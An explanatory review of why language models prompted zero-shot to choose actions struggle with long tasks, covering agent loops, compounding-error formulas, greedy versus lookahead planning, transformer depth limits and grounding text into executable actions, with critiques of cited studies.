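# Why language models prompted zero-shot to choose actions struggle with long tasks in interactive environments

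## Using a language model to choose actions

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It can use this ability to choose actions for an agent, a program that acts in an environment step by step to reach a goal. The environment may be a computer game, a simulated house, a website or a gridworld, which is a board of square cells that an agent crosses one cell at a time. Software describes the situation to the model in words, the model writes what to do next, and the software carries that out. The method is called zero-shot action selection when the model has had no training on the environment and its prompt contains no worked examples.

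Language models prompted zero-shot to choose actions often describe a task correctly and name a sensible first step, but fail to finish when the task takes many steps. Researchers disagree about why, partly because several different faults can lead to the same failure. Looking closely at what happens in a single step helps to tell these faults apart.

### The agent loop

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a benchmark that places language models in six existing games, use a plain version of the loop:

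1. The environment produces an observation, and software puts it into words, such as "a wall 5 steps ahead, a wall 2 steps to the left".
2. The software assembles a prompt. It holds the rules of the game, a list of permitted actions with a short description of each, and the recent history of observations and actions.
3. The model writes a reply, which is ordinary text.
4. The software looks for a permitted action in that text. If it finds none, it tells the model that the action was invalid, makes a default move such as doing nothing or going north, and logs the error.
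5. The environment changes in response to the action and produces a new observation.

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so it loses anything that the harness, the software around the model, leaves out of the prompt. BALROG's default history covers 16 observations, so an agent that passed a key 20 steps ago has no record of it unless something later in the history mentions it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same cycle and notes that a fault can enter at any stage and then compound in later rounds.

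### A key, a locked door and a goal

For example, the *Door Key* task from MiniGrid, the Farama Foundation's collection of gridworlds, asks an agent to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The prompt below describes a grid of the smallest size, 5 by 5. It uses the map symbols from *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), but MiniGrid's more primitive actions.

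```
You control an agent in a grid. Reach the goal in as few steps as you can.

# wall    _ floor    A agent    K key    D locked door    G goal

Actions:
turn left / turn right : rotate a quarter turn on the spot
forward                : move one cell in the direction you face
pick up                : take the object in the cell ahead
toggle                 : open the door ahead, if you carry the key

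    0 1 2 3 4
0   # # # # #
1   # K # _ #
2   # _ D _ #
3   # A # G #
4   # # # # #

You face right. You carry nothing. Reply with your next action.
```

A sensible reply is "Get the key first, then unlock the door and go to the goal." Every word of that is right, and none of it is one of the five actions. What the agent has to do is this:

| Step | Action | The agent now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn left | faces up |
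| 2 | forward | stands just below the key |
| 3 | pick up | carries the key |
| 4 | turn right | faces the door |
| 5 | toggle | has an open door ahead |
| 6 | forward | stands in the doorway |
| 7 | forward | stands in the right-hand column |
| 8 | turn right | faces down |
| 9 | forward | reaches the goal |

"Get the key first" covers the first three rows without mentioning any of them. With five actions available at each step, there are 5⁹, or nearly two million, sequences of nine actions. Exactly one of them ends at the goal, and no shorter sequence does.

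The horizon of this task, the number of steps it requires, is therefore nine. Wang and colleagues define the intrinsic horizon as the fewest effective actions an optimal policy needs. They use the minimum because a task doesn't become longer when an agent wastes 50 actions bumping into walls. The horizon also depends on which actions are available. In the version that Arghal and colleagues use, the agent moves up, down, left or right without turning, takes the key by stepping onto it, and opens the door by standing next to it with the key, so the same map takes six moves. An agent with the ready-made skills "get key", "open door" and "go to goal" would need three actions.

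### The same task as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts, usually written as (S, A, p, r, γ).

S is the set of states. A state contains everything that affects what can happen next. Here that is the agent's cell, the direction it faces, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. This grid has fewer than a hundred reachable states. A is the set of actions, five in this case. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Nothing in the example happens by chance, so each action in a given state has one outcome, with probability 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

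The reward r(s, a) is a number that the environment returns after an action. In Door Key, the reward is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. With 100 steps allowed, the reward for the nine-step solution is 0.919. Picking up the key gives no reward by itself. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) states the usual aim, which is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ), from step 0 to the horizon H.

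Many environments show the agent only part of the state. Arghal and colleagues describe a foggy version of their grid where a cell appears once it is within three cells of the agent and no wall blocks the view. The agent then has to act on its history of observations o and actions a. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write this history in *ReAct* as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the policy becomes π(aₜ | cₜ). For a language model, cₜ is roughly the prompt.

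A language model fits this formalism a little awkwardly, because it gives probabilities for pieces of text, and there are far more possible texts than five actions. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "LLM Policy" for a setup in which software reads the model's output as an action and, where necessary, maps it back onto A. The model and the harness together therefore make up the policy in a zero-shot test, and changing either one changes the policy.

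The loop also never requires the model to work out p. To judge an action in advance, an agent needs a world model, which lets it predict the action's effect. *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) separates predicting effects from choosing actions, using a language model to simulate a gridworld in one case and to pick the moves in the other. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, adjusting its policy using rewards from the environment. A zero-shot model gets no such adjustment, so it depends on what its earlier training happened to teach it about keys, doors and maps, and on what it can work out from the prompt.

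### Examples, feedback and room to reason

What a test measures depends partly on how much help the model gets beforehand. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model GPT-3, defines the following terms. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters by training it on data for the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and puts worked examples in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 in that paper. Zero-shot prompting gives the model an instruction in ordinary language and no examples.

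A single example can reveal a lot about a task. One solved run on another grid, for instance, would show that "pick up" works from the neighbouring cell and that the key comes before the door. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) raises this objection to few-shot agents, whose examples may closely resemble the test task. The label "zero-shot" also needs checking, because prompts described that way may contain an example. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) uses one solved household task in each prompt, which is one-shot in the GPT-3 paper's terms. A prompt that includes the history of the current run can still be zero-shot, since that history records the model's own moves and not a demonstration.

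Methods also differ in when the model sees the results of its actions. In an open-loop setup, the model writes the whole plan before acting. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as π(aₜ | o₀), meaning that every action depends only on the first observation. *Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (2025) includes an open-loop prompt for the full sequence of actions from the current state to the end of the task. In a closed-loop setup, the model chooses one action, sees the result, and chooses again.

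On the key-and-door grid, an open-loop plan can in principle work as well as a closed-loop one, because the whole map is visible and no action fails by chance. If the lock could jam, an open-loop agent would keep following its plan and walk into the shut door. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier language-model planners for assuming that every step succeeds, and compare closed-loop feedback to a person at a locked door who finds that one key does not fit and tries another. But acting on feedback requires the model to make nine separate choices on this grid, and it could get any of them wrong.

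Then there is the question of whether the model may write anything before it commits to an action. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) compares an "Action Only" prompt, which simply asks for the next move, with a "Simple Plan" prompt, which encourages the model to reason about the next steps first. Yao and colleagues treat a written thought as an extra kind of action, one that leaves the environment untouched and only adds to the context for later choices. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, put the same idea as a product:

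π(zₜ, aₜ | sₜ) = π(zₜ | sₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ, zₜ)

Here z is the reasoning. The first factor is the probability that the model writes z, and the second is the probability of the action given z. The model can use the reasoning for explicit lookahead, which means judging an action by simulating what could follow it. The wording of the prompt does not determine whether the model writes reasoning first. For example, Arghal and colleagues accept only an action in a fixed format as the final answer, but the model they test, GPT-OSS-20B, writes reasoning before it answers.

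### Six explanations for failure

Suppose a model replies "get the key first" and the agent never reaches the goal. There are at least six candidate explanations.

1. **Failed grounding.** The harness cannot turn the reply into an action that the environment accepts and that is possible in the current state. "Get the key" is not on the list, and "toggle" is on the list but achieves nothing without the key, a distinction that *Empowering Large Language Model Agents through Action Learning* (2024) also draws.
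2. **A wrong world model.** The model predicts the effects of actions incorrectly, for instance by treating "forward" as "up" whichever way the agent faces. Yu and colleagues argue that such errors compound as the model simulates further ahead.
3. **Failed plan synthesis.** The model can predict where any given sequence of moves leads, but it does not produce the one sequence in two million that leads to the goal.
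4. **Too little exploration.** In a foggy grid, or one whose rules the prompt leaves out, the agent settles on a course before it has found the key or learned what "toggle" does. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark of long interactive tasks, describes this as settling early without systematic testing of hypotheses.
5. **Unreliable execution.** The model has the right nine-step plan and departs from it, perhaps by skipping a turn or losing track of whether it already holds the key. The knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right action and takes another, is a close relative.
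6. **Test conditions that hide ability.** The model could do the task, but the set-up prevents it, through an unclear prompt, a short history, a tight limit on steps or a ban on written reasoning.

Ordinary design choices are enough to raise the sixth possibility. BALROG's prompt for its simplest gridworld describes "pick up" as taking the object below the agent, but a later tip refers to an object in front of it. Arghal and colleagues stop a run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest path, to exclude agents that move back and forth. On the nine-step grid, that rule would leave four spare actions. The GPT-3 paper acknowledges that zero-shot tests are sometimes "unfairly hard", because even a person may not know what format an answer should take.

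The record of a run often doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose the agent's first action is "forward", which sends it into a wall. The model may have misjudged the effect of the action, or it may have had the correct plan but left out the opening turn. The harness may also have translated "go forward to the key" too literally. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) makes the general point that final success alone cannot distinguish a bad plan from a good plan badly carried out. Wang and colleagues sort failed runs into seven categories, including planning errors, false assumptions and forgotten constraints, and a run can fall under several. These categories are useful for describing what went wrong in a run, but they don't show whether a planning error came from a faulty world model or from a failure to search.

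Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different explanations. If a model fails even when given a correct plan, plan synthesis cannot be the only problem. Asking the model to predict where a given series of moves leads tests its world model without requiring it to plan, and a game that withholds its rules demands more exploration. Changing how the harness translates the model's replies tests grounding, while allowing a longer history or more steps can reveal ability that the original conditions hid. Mathematical arguments can show how small errors add up over a long task, but not what causes them.

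## Mathematical arguments about long horizons

### Compounding error

The simplest mathematical argument about long tasks needs one number, the probability p that a model gets a single step right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it into a formula for how long a task the model can finish. They make two assumptions. The first is that p stays the same at every step, whatever happened before. The second is that the model never repairs a mistake, so one wrong step ruins the run. A task of t steps then succeeds only if all t steps go right, which has probability

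p × p × … × p = pᵗ

The horizon length H is the task length at which this probability falls to a chosen level s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H · ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. For a few values of p, with the nine-step key-and-door task for comparison:

| Step accuracy p | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Chance of finishing nine steps |
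|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 3 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 23 | 91% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 224 | 99.1% |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 | 2,232 | 99.9% |

People often read this as bad news. The AI researcher Yann LeCun relied on similar assumptions in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model writes one piece of text at a time, each based on the text so far). Sinha and colleagues point out that the same formula also implies that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the horizon when accuracy is already high. Raising step accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point adds less than a tenth of a step to the 50% horizon at p = 0.9, about 8 steps at p = 0.99, and about 350 at p = 0.998. When p is close to 1, H is roughly ln(2) / (1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Going from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% looks like slowing progress on a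 single-step test, but each improvement roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time.

The assumption that errors are permanent is often false. On the key-and-door grid, no single mistake rules out success, since the agent can turn back after a wrong turn. If an agent repairs a fraction r of its errors, and the repairs take no extra steps, the chance that a step does lasting harm drops from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). A model with p = 0.99 that repairs nine errors in ten therefore has a 50% horizon of 693 steps instead of 69.

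Correcting an error usually takes extra moves, though. Take a corridor 100 moves long, where each move goes forward with probability 0.9 and backward with probability 0.1. The chance of 100 correct moves in a row is about 1 in 38,000, but the agent advances 0.8 of a cell per move on average, so it reaches the end after about 125 moves. Whether a run succeeds therefore depends on the step limit. Nearly every run would fail with a limit of 100 moves, but nearly every run would succeed with a limit of 1.5 times the shortest path, the rule that Arghal and colleagues use. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their own accuracy measure gives no credit for self-correction, which they consider promising for tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

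Step accuracy can also change during a task, and the probability of success is then the product p₁ · p₂ · … · pₜ. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, the 50% horizon falls from 69 steps to 29. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy fell during a run in models that answer without written reasoning. If the error rate starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% of its current value at each step, as it might for someone who improves with practice, the probability of success levels off near 61% and never falls to 50%.

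Errors may also cluster in some tasks. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 99%. The formula then predicts less than a 1% chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake, but the true figure is about 50%. So even an accurately measured average isn't enough to predict success on long tasks.

The term p also combines every way a step can go wrong, from a reply the harness cannot read to a plan that could never have worked. The formula treats all these errors as random, but some may have a systematic cause.

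### Choosing without looking ahead

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) argues that models fail on long tasks mainly because they take whichever action looks best now. It argues that ordinary step-by-step reasoning amounts to a greedy policy. In each state s, the model assigns each action a score, û(s, a), for how plausible it looks locally, and takes the action with the highest score.

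They set up the problem so that the environment cannot be blamed. Nothing happens by chance, the agent sees the full state, and the planner can find out where any action leads. The score û may be anything at all, and in particular it need not estimate long-run reward. They then prove three propositions:

1. Suppose the score ranks one action above another in some state. Then for any horizon of at least two steps and any number M, there is an environment in which the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least M.
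2. Beam search keeps several partial plans alive at each step, ranked by their total score so far. For any fixed number of plans, there is an environment in which beam search drops the only optimal plan after the first step and earns 0.
3. There are environments in which policies that rely on the step-wise score earn 0, while a policy that simulates one step ahead earns the most possible.

The proofs all use a small environment that can trap the agent. For example, suppose an agent faces four doors, each of which locks once the agent has gone through it. After going through a door, the agent takes one more step and the task ends.

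| Door | Local score | Reward for going through | Reward on the next step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grey | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The greedy policy takes the red door and earns 0. Beam search that keeps two plans picks red and green, so it drops the grey door before any reward appears. Keeping four plans would include the grey door, but adding another attractive door would exclude it again. A policy that adds up the rewards of both steps gets totals of 0, 0, 0 and 10 and takes the grey door. If the 10 were a million, the greedy policy would lose a million, so greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad.

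Without the locks, the agent could walk back out of the red room. If it also remembered that the room was empty, a bad first choice would waste a few steps instead of losing the whole reward.

### Traps in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues look for the same pattern in questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts with entities as nodes and relations as links. The agent starts at an entity mentioned in the question and follows one link at a time towards the answer. The questions come from three existing datasets. WebQSP mostly needs one or two links, CWQ typically needs two to four, and GrailQA has more varied combinations. Each question comes with a piece of the graph that is certain to contain a path to the answer. The experiments vary only whether the agent picks its next link greedily, by beam search that keeps up to eight plans, by simulating each option two steps forward,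 or with FLARE, their own method.

FLARE is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures through repeated simulated runs. At each decision it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions for each new state in the search.
2. FLARE simulates 16 runs, each up to three steps deep. It favours actions that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
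3. A language model scores whole simulated runs by comparing them with one another.
4. FLARE passes each score back to every action on that run, so an action's value is the average over the runs that went through it.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest value, and the search starts again from the new state.

To measure short-sightedness, some first moves are labeled as traps before any agent runs. A trap ranks among the top moves by local score but leads to a region from which the answer is unreachable or much further away. Every question in this test also has at least one first move that is not a trap. The accuracy figures below are averages over four models (two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o) and two agent frameworks.

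| Method | Accuracy on CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | First move is a trap | Average step of first error | Reaches answer after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

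Looking further ahead goes with higher accuracy on all three sets. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did better with FLARE than GPT-4o did with greedy choice in five of six comparisons, and trailed by a tenth of a point in the sixth. FLARE takes a fair amount of computation. With the small model, it used about 21,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) to reach 74.9% average accuracy, and needed about 61,000 to do as well without the limit on candidate actions.

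The authors also manually sorted 50 failed runs per method and dataset by type of failure. Greedy choice and beam search failed mostly because an attractive early move ruined the rest of the run. In the failed FLARE runs, agents more often went in circles or stopped too early.

The trap results are less convincing than they look. All the methods did about equally well after a forced correct first move, and all of them failed after a forced trap. But some traps are defined as places from which no path leads to the answer, so any method would fail there. The trap labels also use the same local score that the greedy policy follows, so a greedy agent will tend to choose traps.

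The trap figures are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. On CWQ, beam search entered a trap on 72.4% of first moves and reached the answer after a first error 11.1% of the time. At those rates, its accuracy should be at most about 36%, but it scored at least 51.3% with every model. Perhaps the trap rates come from a harder subset of the questions.

### Is written reasoning greedy?

The propositions apply to language models only if written reasoning is a kind of local scoring, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

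Picking the action with the highest score is optimal whenever the scores reflect long-run value. Suppose an action's score is the total reward that follows it if every later choice is the best available, a quantity written Q*(s, a) in reinforcement learning. The four doors then score 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the greedy policy takes the grey one. Training can push a model's preferences closer to scores of this kind.

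Wang and colleagues report a result consistent with this in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. A policy trained with reinforcement learning that reasoned before acting succeeded on 77.4% of tasks without tree search. FLARE succeeded on 77.8%, a difference of less than one task in a sample of 200. ReAct, which alternates written thoughts and actions, succeeded on 61.3% without reinforcement learning or tree search.

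A model can also look ahead by reasoning in writing before it chooses. It might write that the red door leads to an empty room and locks, while the grey door leads to the prize. The proofs don't cover this two-step simulation, because they fix the score first and then build an environment where it fails. That works only if the score stays the same when someone moves the prize to another door, and a model that reads the map in its prompt can change its scores when the map changes. Because each environment is built to fit a particular score, the third proposition also cannot mean that every local score fails in the same environment. A score that happened to rank the grey door first would earn the 10.

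The paper also uses its definitions inconsistently. In the formal setup, the greedy policy picks the action that maximises r̂(s, a, T(s, a)), where r̂ is a signal of how good a step is and T(s, a) is the state that the action leads to. Computing this requires simulating the action, so the greedy policy already includes one step of simulation. The propositions use a different score, the arbitrary û. The proof about one-step lookahead adds up two rewards, which is depth two by the appendix's definition. At depth one by that definition, all four doors tie at 0. The appendix's rule breaks ties by local score, so the agent walks through the red door.

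So the experiments compare agents that look one, two and three steps ahead, and all of them can fall into a trap that is deep enough. The appendix proves this too. For a task of H steps and a lookahead of depth k, there are environments where the policy falls short of the best possible total by at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. On a 31-step task, looking two steps ahead can forfeit ten full rewards, and looking five steps ahead can still forfeit five. The difference between reasoning and planning then looks more like a matter of depth than of kind.

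Besides changing the lookahead depth, FLARE has a language model judge whole runs, and no condition isolates the effect of this judge. On the graph questions, the lookahead also uses the true transition function. The results support the claim that these models choose better when given accurate consequences of their actions, but they don't establish whether a model could have worked out those consequences itself.

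### Fixed depth and written reasoning

The transformer architecture is a separate reason to expect trouble when a model has to answer at once. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass every token of their input through a fixed number of layers. The network handles all positions in parallel within a layer, but it runs the layers one after another. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work within each layer, but a model with 60 layers still does 60 rounds of work before it emits its next token, whether the prompt describes nine moves or nine thousand.

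*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what follows from this. Researchers compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of NOT, AND, OR and majority gates can solve, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Each part of a transformer layer can be replaced with a small circuit, and these circuits can be joined together. Since the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the combined circuit. A transformer that answers immediately can therefore solve only problems in TC⁰, provided that its arithmetic precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

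Two problems that probably lie outside TC⁰ matter for agents. The first is simulating any given finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and changes its state according to a table. Following a list of moves across a grid of fixed size is a task of this type, but the result concerns the hardest such machines, and the small key-and-door grid may well be an easy one. The second is deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links, which is close to deciding whether an agent can reach its goal.

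Written reasoning relaxes the limit because each token that the model writes goes back in as input and passes through all the layers again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much this helps for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
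| About log n | At most slightly more, and still not the path problem |
| About n | Simulating any finite-state machine |
| About n² | The path problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token per step, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To read the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. A model does something similar on the grid when it writes "I now face up" after the first turn, because it can then read its direction from the text instead of replaying the turns from the start.

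The limits on what a transformer can do without written steps depend on unproved conjectures, because nobody had shown that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of all polynomial-time problems when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey in August 2026. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which one position draws on others, and a slightly modified way of normalising the numbers inside the network.

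In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove a newer theorem that does not rely on the conjectures. If the number of written steps is at least proportional to the input length n, raising that number to any power above 1 lets transformers solve new problems. For instance, transformers can solve some problems with about n^1.01 steps that they cannot solve with any constant multiple of n steps. The proof builds on the time hierarchy theorem, an established result that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

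In a closed loop, the model no longer has to track a long series of moves internally, but choosing the first move can still require working out what becomes possible eight moves later. The fixed-depth argument therefore applies most strongly to models that must act immediately, and much less to 2026 models that write long reasoning before they act.

### From worst cases to actual models

A proven limit on what transformers can compute holds for every setting of a network's weights. If a problem does lie outside TC⁰, no amount of training will teach a transformer of fixed depth to solve it for inputs of every size without writing out intermediate steps. The positive results are weaker in practice because they guarantee only that some setting of the weights would solve the problem, and training may never find it. Merrill and Sabharwal say they study what transformers can express, not what they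 can learn.

Such limits also describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so they don't rule out a correct answer on any particular nine-step grid. A large network could have enough layers to solve that grid, or might even have memorised the answer. The greedy-choice propositions prove that there are environments where greedy choices do badly, but not how common those environments are. Researchers have to examine a household task or a computer game to find out whether it contains many actions that the agent can't undo.

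Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating the formal results to trained models is a central challenge for the field. Trained models can fall well short of what the theory allows. Adding up a list of numbers is in TC⁰, so in principle a transformer can do it without writing any intermediate steps. But when Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a table and give only the total, even a model with about a trillion parameters could not reliably handle more than six numbers.

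## Experiments on turning text into executable actions

The arguments about long horizons take for granted that a model's choice reaches the environment. But grounding can fail first, and on the key-and-door grid it can do so in three ways:

| Model's reply | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Get the key first, then unlock the door." | Unreadable: the harness finds no action in the text |
| "unlock door" | Nonexistent: it has the form of an action, but the environment has no such action |
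| "toggle", before the agent has the key | Impossible: the action exists but achieves nothing in the current state |

A harness can catch unreadable replies and nonexistent actions by checking each reply against a list of actions. Catching an impossible action in advance is harder, because that check depends on the current state and the rules of the environment.

### Mapping free text to the nearest action

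In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang and colleagues asked models such as GPT-3 to write plans for VirtualHome, a simulated home with 42 basic actions. The plans often read well but didn't run. "I first walk to the bedroom" breaks the template "walk to" plus a place. "Microwave the chocolate milk" uses words that the simulator doesn't know, and "open TV" should be "switch on TV". Their remedy works as follows:

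1. List every step that the simulator accepts. Combining actions with objects gives 47,522 of them.
2. Use a second, smaller language model to turn each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for phrases with similar meanings.
3. Have GPT-3 write several candidate phrases for the next step, and embed those too.
4. Score each pairing of a candidate â with an accepted step a as C(â, a) + β · P(â). C is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. P is the average log probability that GPT-3 gives to its own phrase, and β sets how much that counts.
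5. Add the accepted step with the highest score to the plan, and ask GPT-3 for the next one.

GPT-3 therefore continues from wording that the simulator accepts. When the researchers translated each plan only after GPT-3 had finished it, the share of executable plans fell from 73% to 40%.

| Plans | Executable | Correct, according to human judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
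| GPT-3, mapped | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters), free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, mapped | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| Written by people | 100% | 70.1% |

Mapping accounts for only part of the gain. The full method also puts a more relevant example in the prompt, and GPT-3 reached 36% with the other changes alone.

A plan is executable only if every step works, so the share of executable plans understates the share of executable steps. GPT-3's free-text plans averaged 9.7 steps, and 7.8% of the plans were executable. If steps fail independently, that means about 77% of the steps were executable. On the same assumption, about 96% of steps were executable in the mapped plans, which averaged 7.4 steps.

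Mapping made the plans less correct because VirtualHome's accepted steps could not express everything GPT-3 had generated. The judges read each plan and decided whether it would complete the task. They could easily understand "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", but no single accepted step covers all of that, so the mapping lost part of it. Some mapped plans also stopped early because VirtualHome had no step close to the one GPT-3 had generated.

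The list of accepted steps is also the same in every state. It includes "grab milk" even when the fridge is shut, and GPT-3 received no observations that could have shown that the fridge was shut. Every mapped step is readable and on the list, so the 27% of mapped plans that still failed presumably included a step that was impossible at that moment.

### Weighting preference by feasibility

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, deal with impossible actions directly. Their system, SayCan, controls a robot in an office kitchen. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, SayCan does the following:

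1. For every skill, it computes the probability that the language model PaLM gives to the description as the next line of the plan. This is p(ℓ | i), where ℓ is the description and i is the user's instruction plus the skills already chosen.
2. It estimates p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current state s. This comes from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is the probability of success.
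3. It multiplies the two numbers, carries out the skill with the highest product, and repeats until "done" wins.

Suppose a user wants an apple and none is in view. PaLM might give "pick up the apple" a score of 0.5 and "find an apple" a score of 0.3. If their chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for an apple. PaLM never writes free text, which rules out unreadable replies and nonexistent actions.

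The team tested SayCan on 101 instructions. The table gives the share for which human raters thought the chosen skills would do the job.

| Method | All 101 instructions | 11 that test awareness of the current state | 15 long ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference × feasibility | 84% | 64% | 73% |
| Preference alone | 67% | 18% | 67% |
| Free text mapped to the nearest skill | 74% | 36% | 60% |

Feasibility mattered most for instructions whose right answer depended on the robot's situation, such as putting a can on the counter when part of the job was already done. SayCan got seven of those eleven instructions right, while choosing by preference alone got two right. The results on the fifteen long instructions show very little, since the success rates of 73%, 67% and 60% are only eleven, ten and nine successes. Most of SayCan's failures on them came from PaLM choosing "done" too soon, for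 instance after fetching one object out of two. A feasibility estimate can't prevent this, because stopping is always feasible.

When the robot carried out the skills, it completed 74% of all the instructions and 47% of the long ones. SayCan's prompt contains worked examples, so it is few-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definition, although Ahn and colleagues describe it as zero-shot.

Games and websites rarely come with trained estimates of feasibility. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Progress and Feasibility*, learn a substitute from refused actions. After an agent attempts 50 practice tasks, a language model compares the actions the environment accepted with those it refused, and writes short Python functions that predict refusals. The system discards any function that would have blocked an accepted action, and keeps those that catch the most refusals. During the real task, these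 functions check each proposed action and send it back with a reason if they predict a refusal. This reduced invalid actions, but a zero-shot agent doesn't get 50 practice tasks.

### Menus and constrained output

A simpler remedy is to list actions in the prompt and ask the model to pick one. The list can include every action or only those that make sense at that point, but the second option requires someone to work out which actions those are.

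*Sequential Discrete Action Selection via Blocking Conditions and Resolutions* (Hoffmeister, Scassellati and Rakita, 2024) describes a harness that adds actions to the menu when an earlier action fails. If a simulated robot has to put milk on a counter, the menu starts with only the action that achieves the goal, "place milk on counter". This fails because the robot isn't holding the milk, so the harness adds "grasp milk". That fails because the milk is out of sight, so the harness adds actions that might reveal it, such as opening the fridge or the oven. The language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, picks one action at a time from the menu.

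With this method, the robot completed 177 of 200 runs across four kitchen tasks. ProgPrompt, in which a language model writes the plan as a program, completed 77 with an action that finds objects automatically and 26 without it. FF-Replan, a classical planner that makes a new plan when something goes wrong, completed 38.

Hoffmeister and colleagues suggest that models may be poor at writing a whole plan but good at choosing one action at a time. Their experiment can't really show this, because people wrote down by hand what could block each action and what might fix it. The menus of actions averaged between 11 and 14 options depending on the task, and the robot had 100 actions per run. Choosing from the menu at random might have finished a fair number of runs, but they didn't test this. GPT-3.5 also sometimes chose actions that weren't on the menu. Many failed runs looped until they reached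 the action limit, even though the prompt asked the model not to loop.

A menu of currently possible actions can even reveal how to solve the task. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, found this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the menu lists "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only if the agent can see the bowl there. They wrote a script that searches the room in a fixed order and uses only the menu. It solved all 134 games in the test set of unfamiliar rooms, but 19% after they added fake "take" actions at every location.

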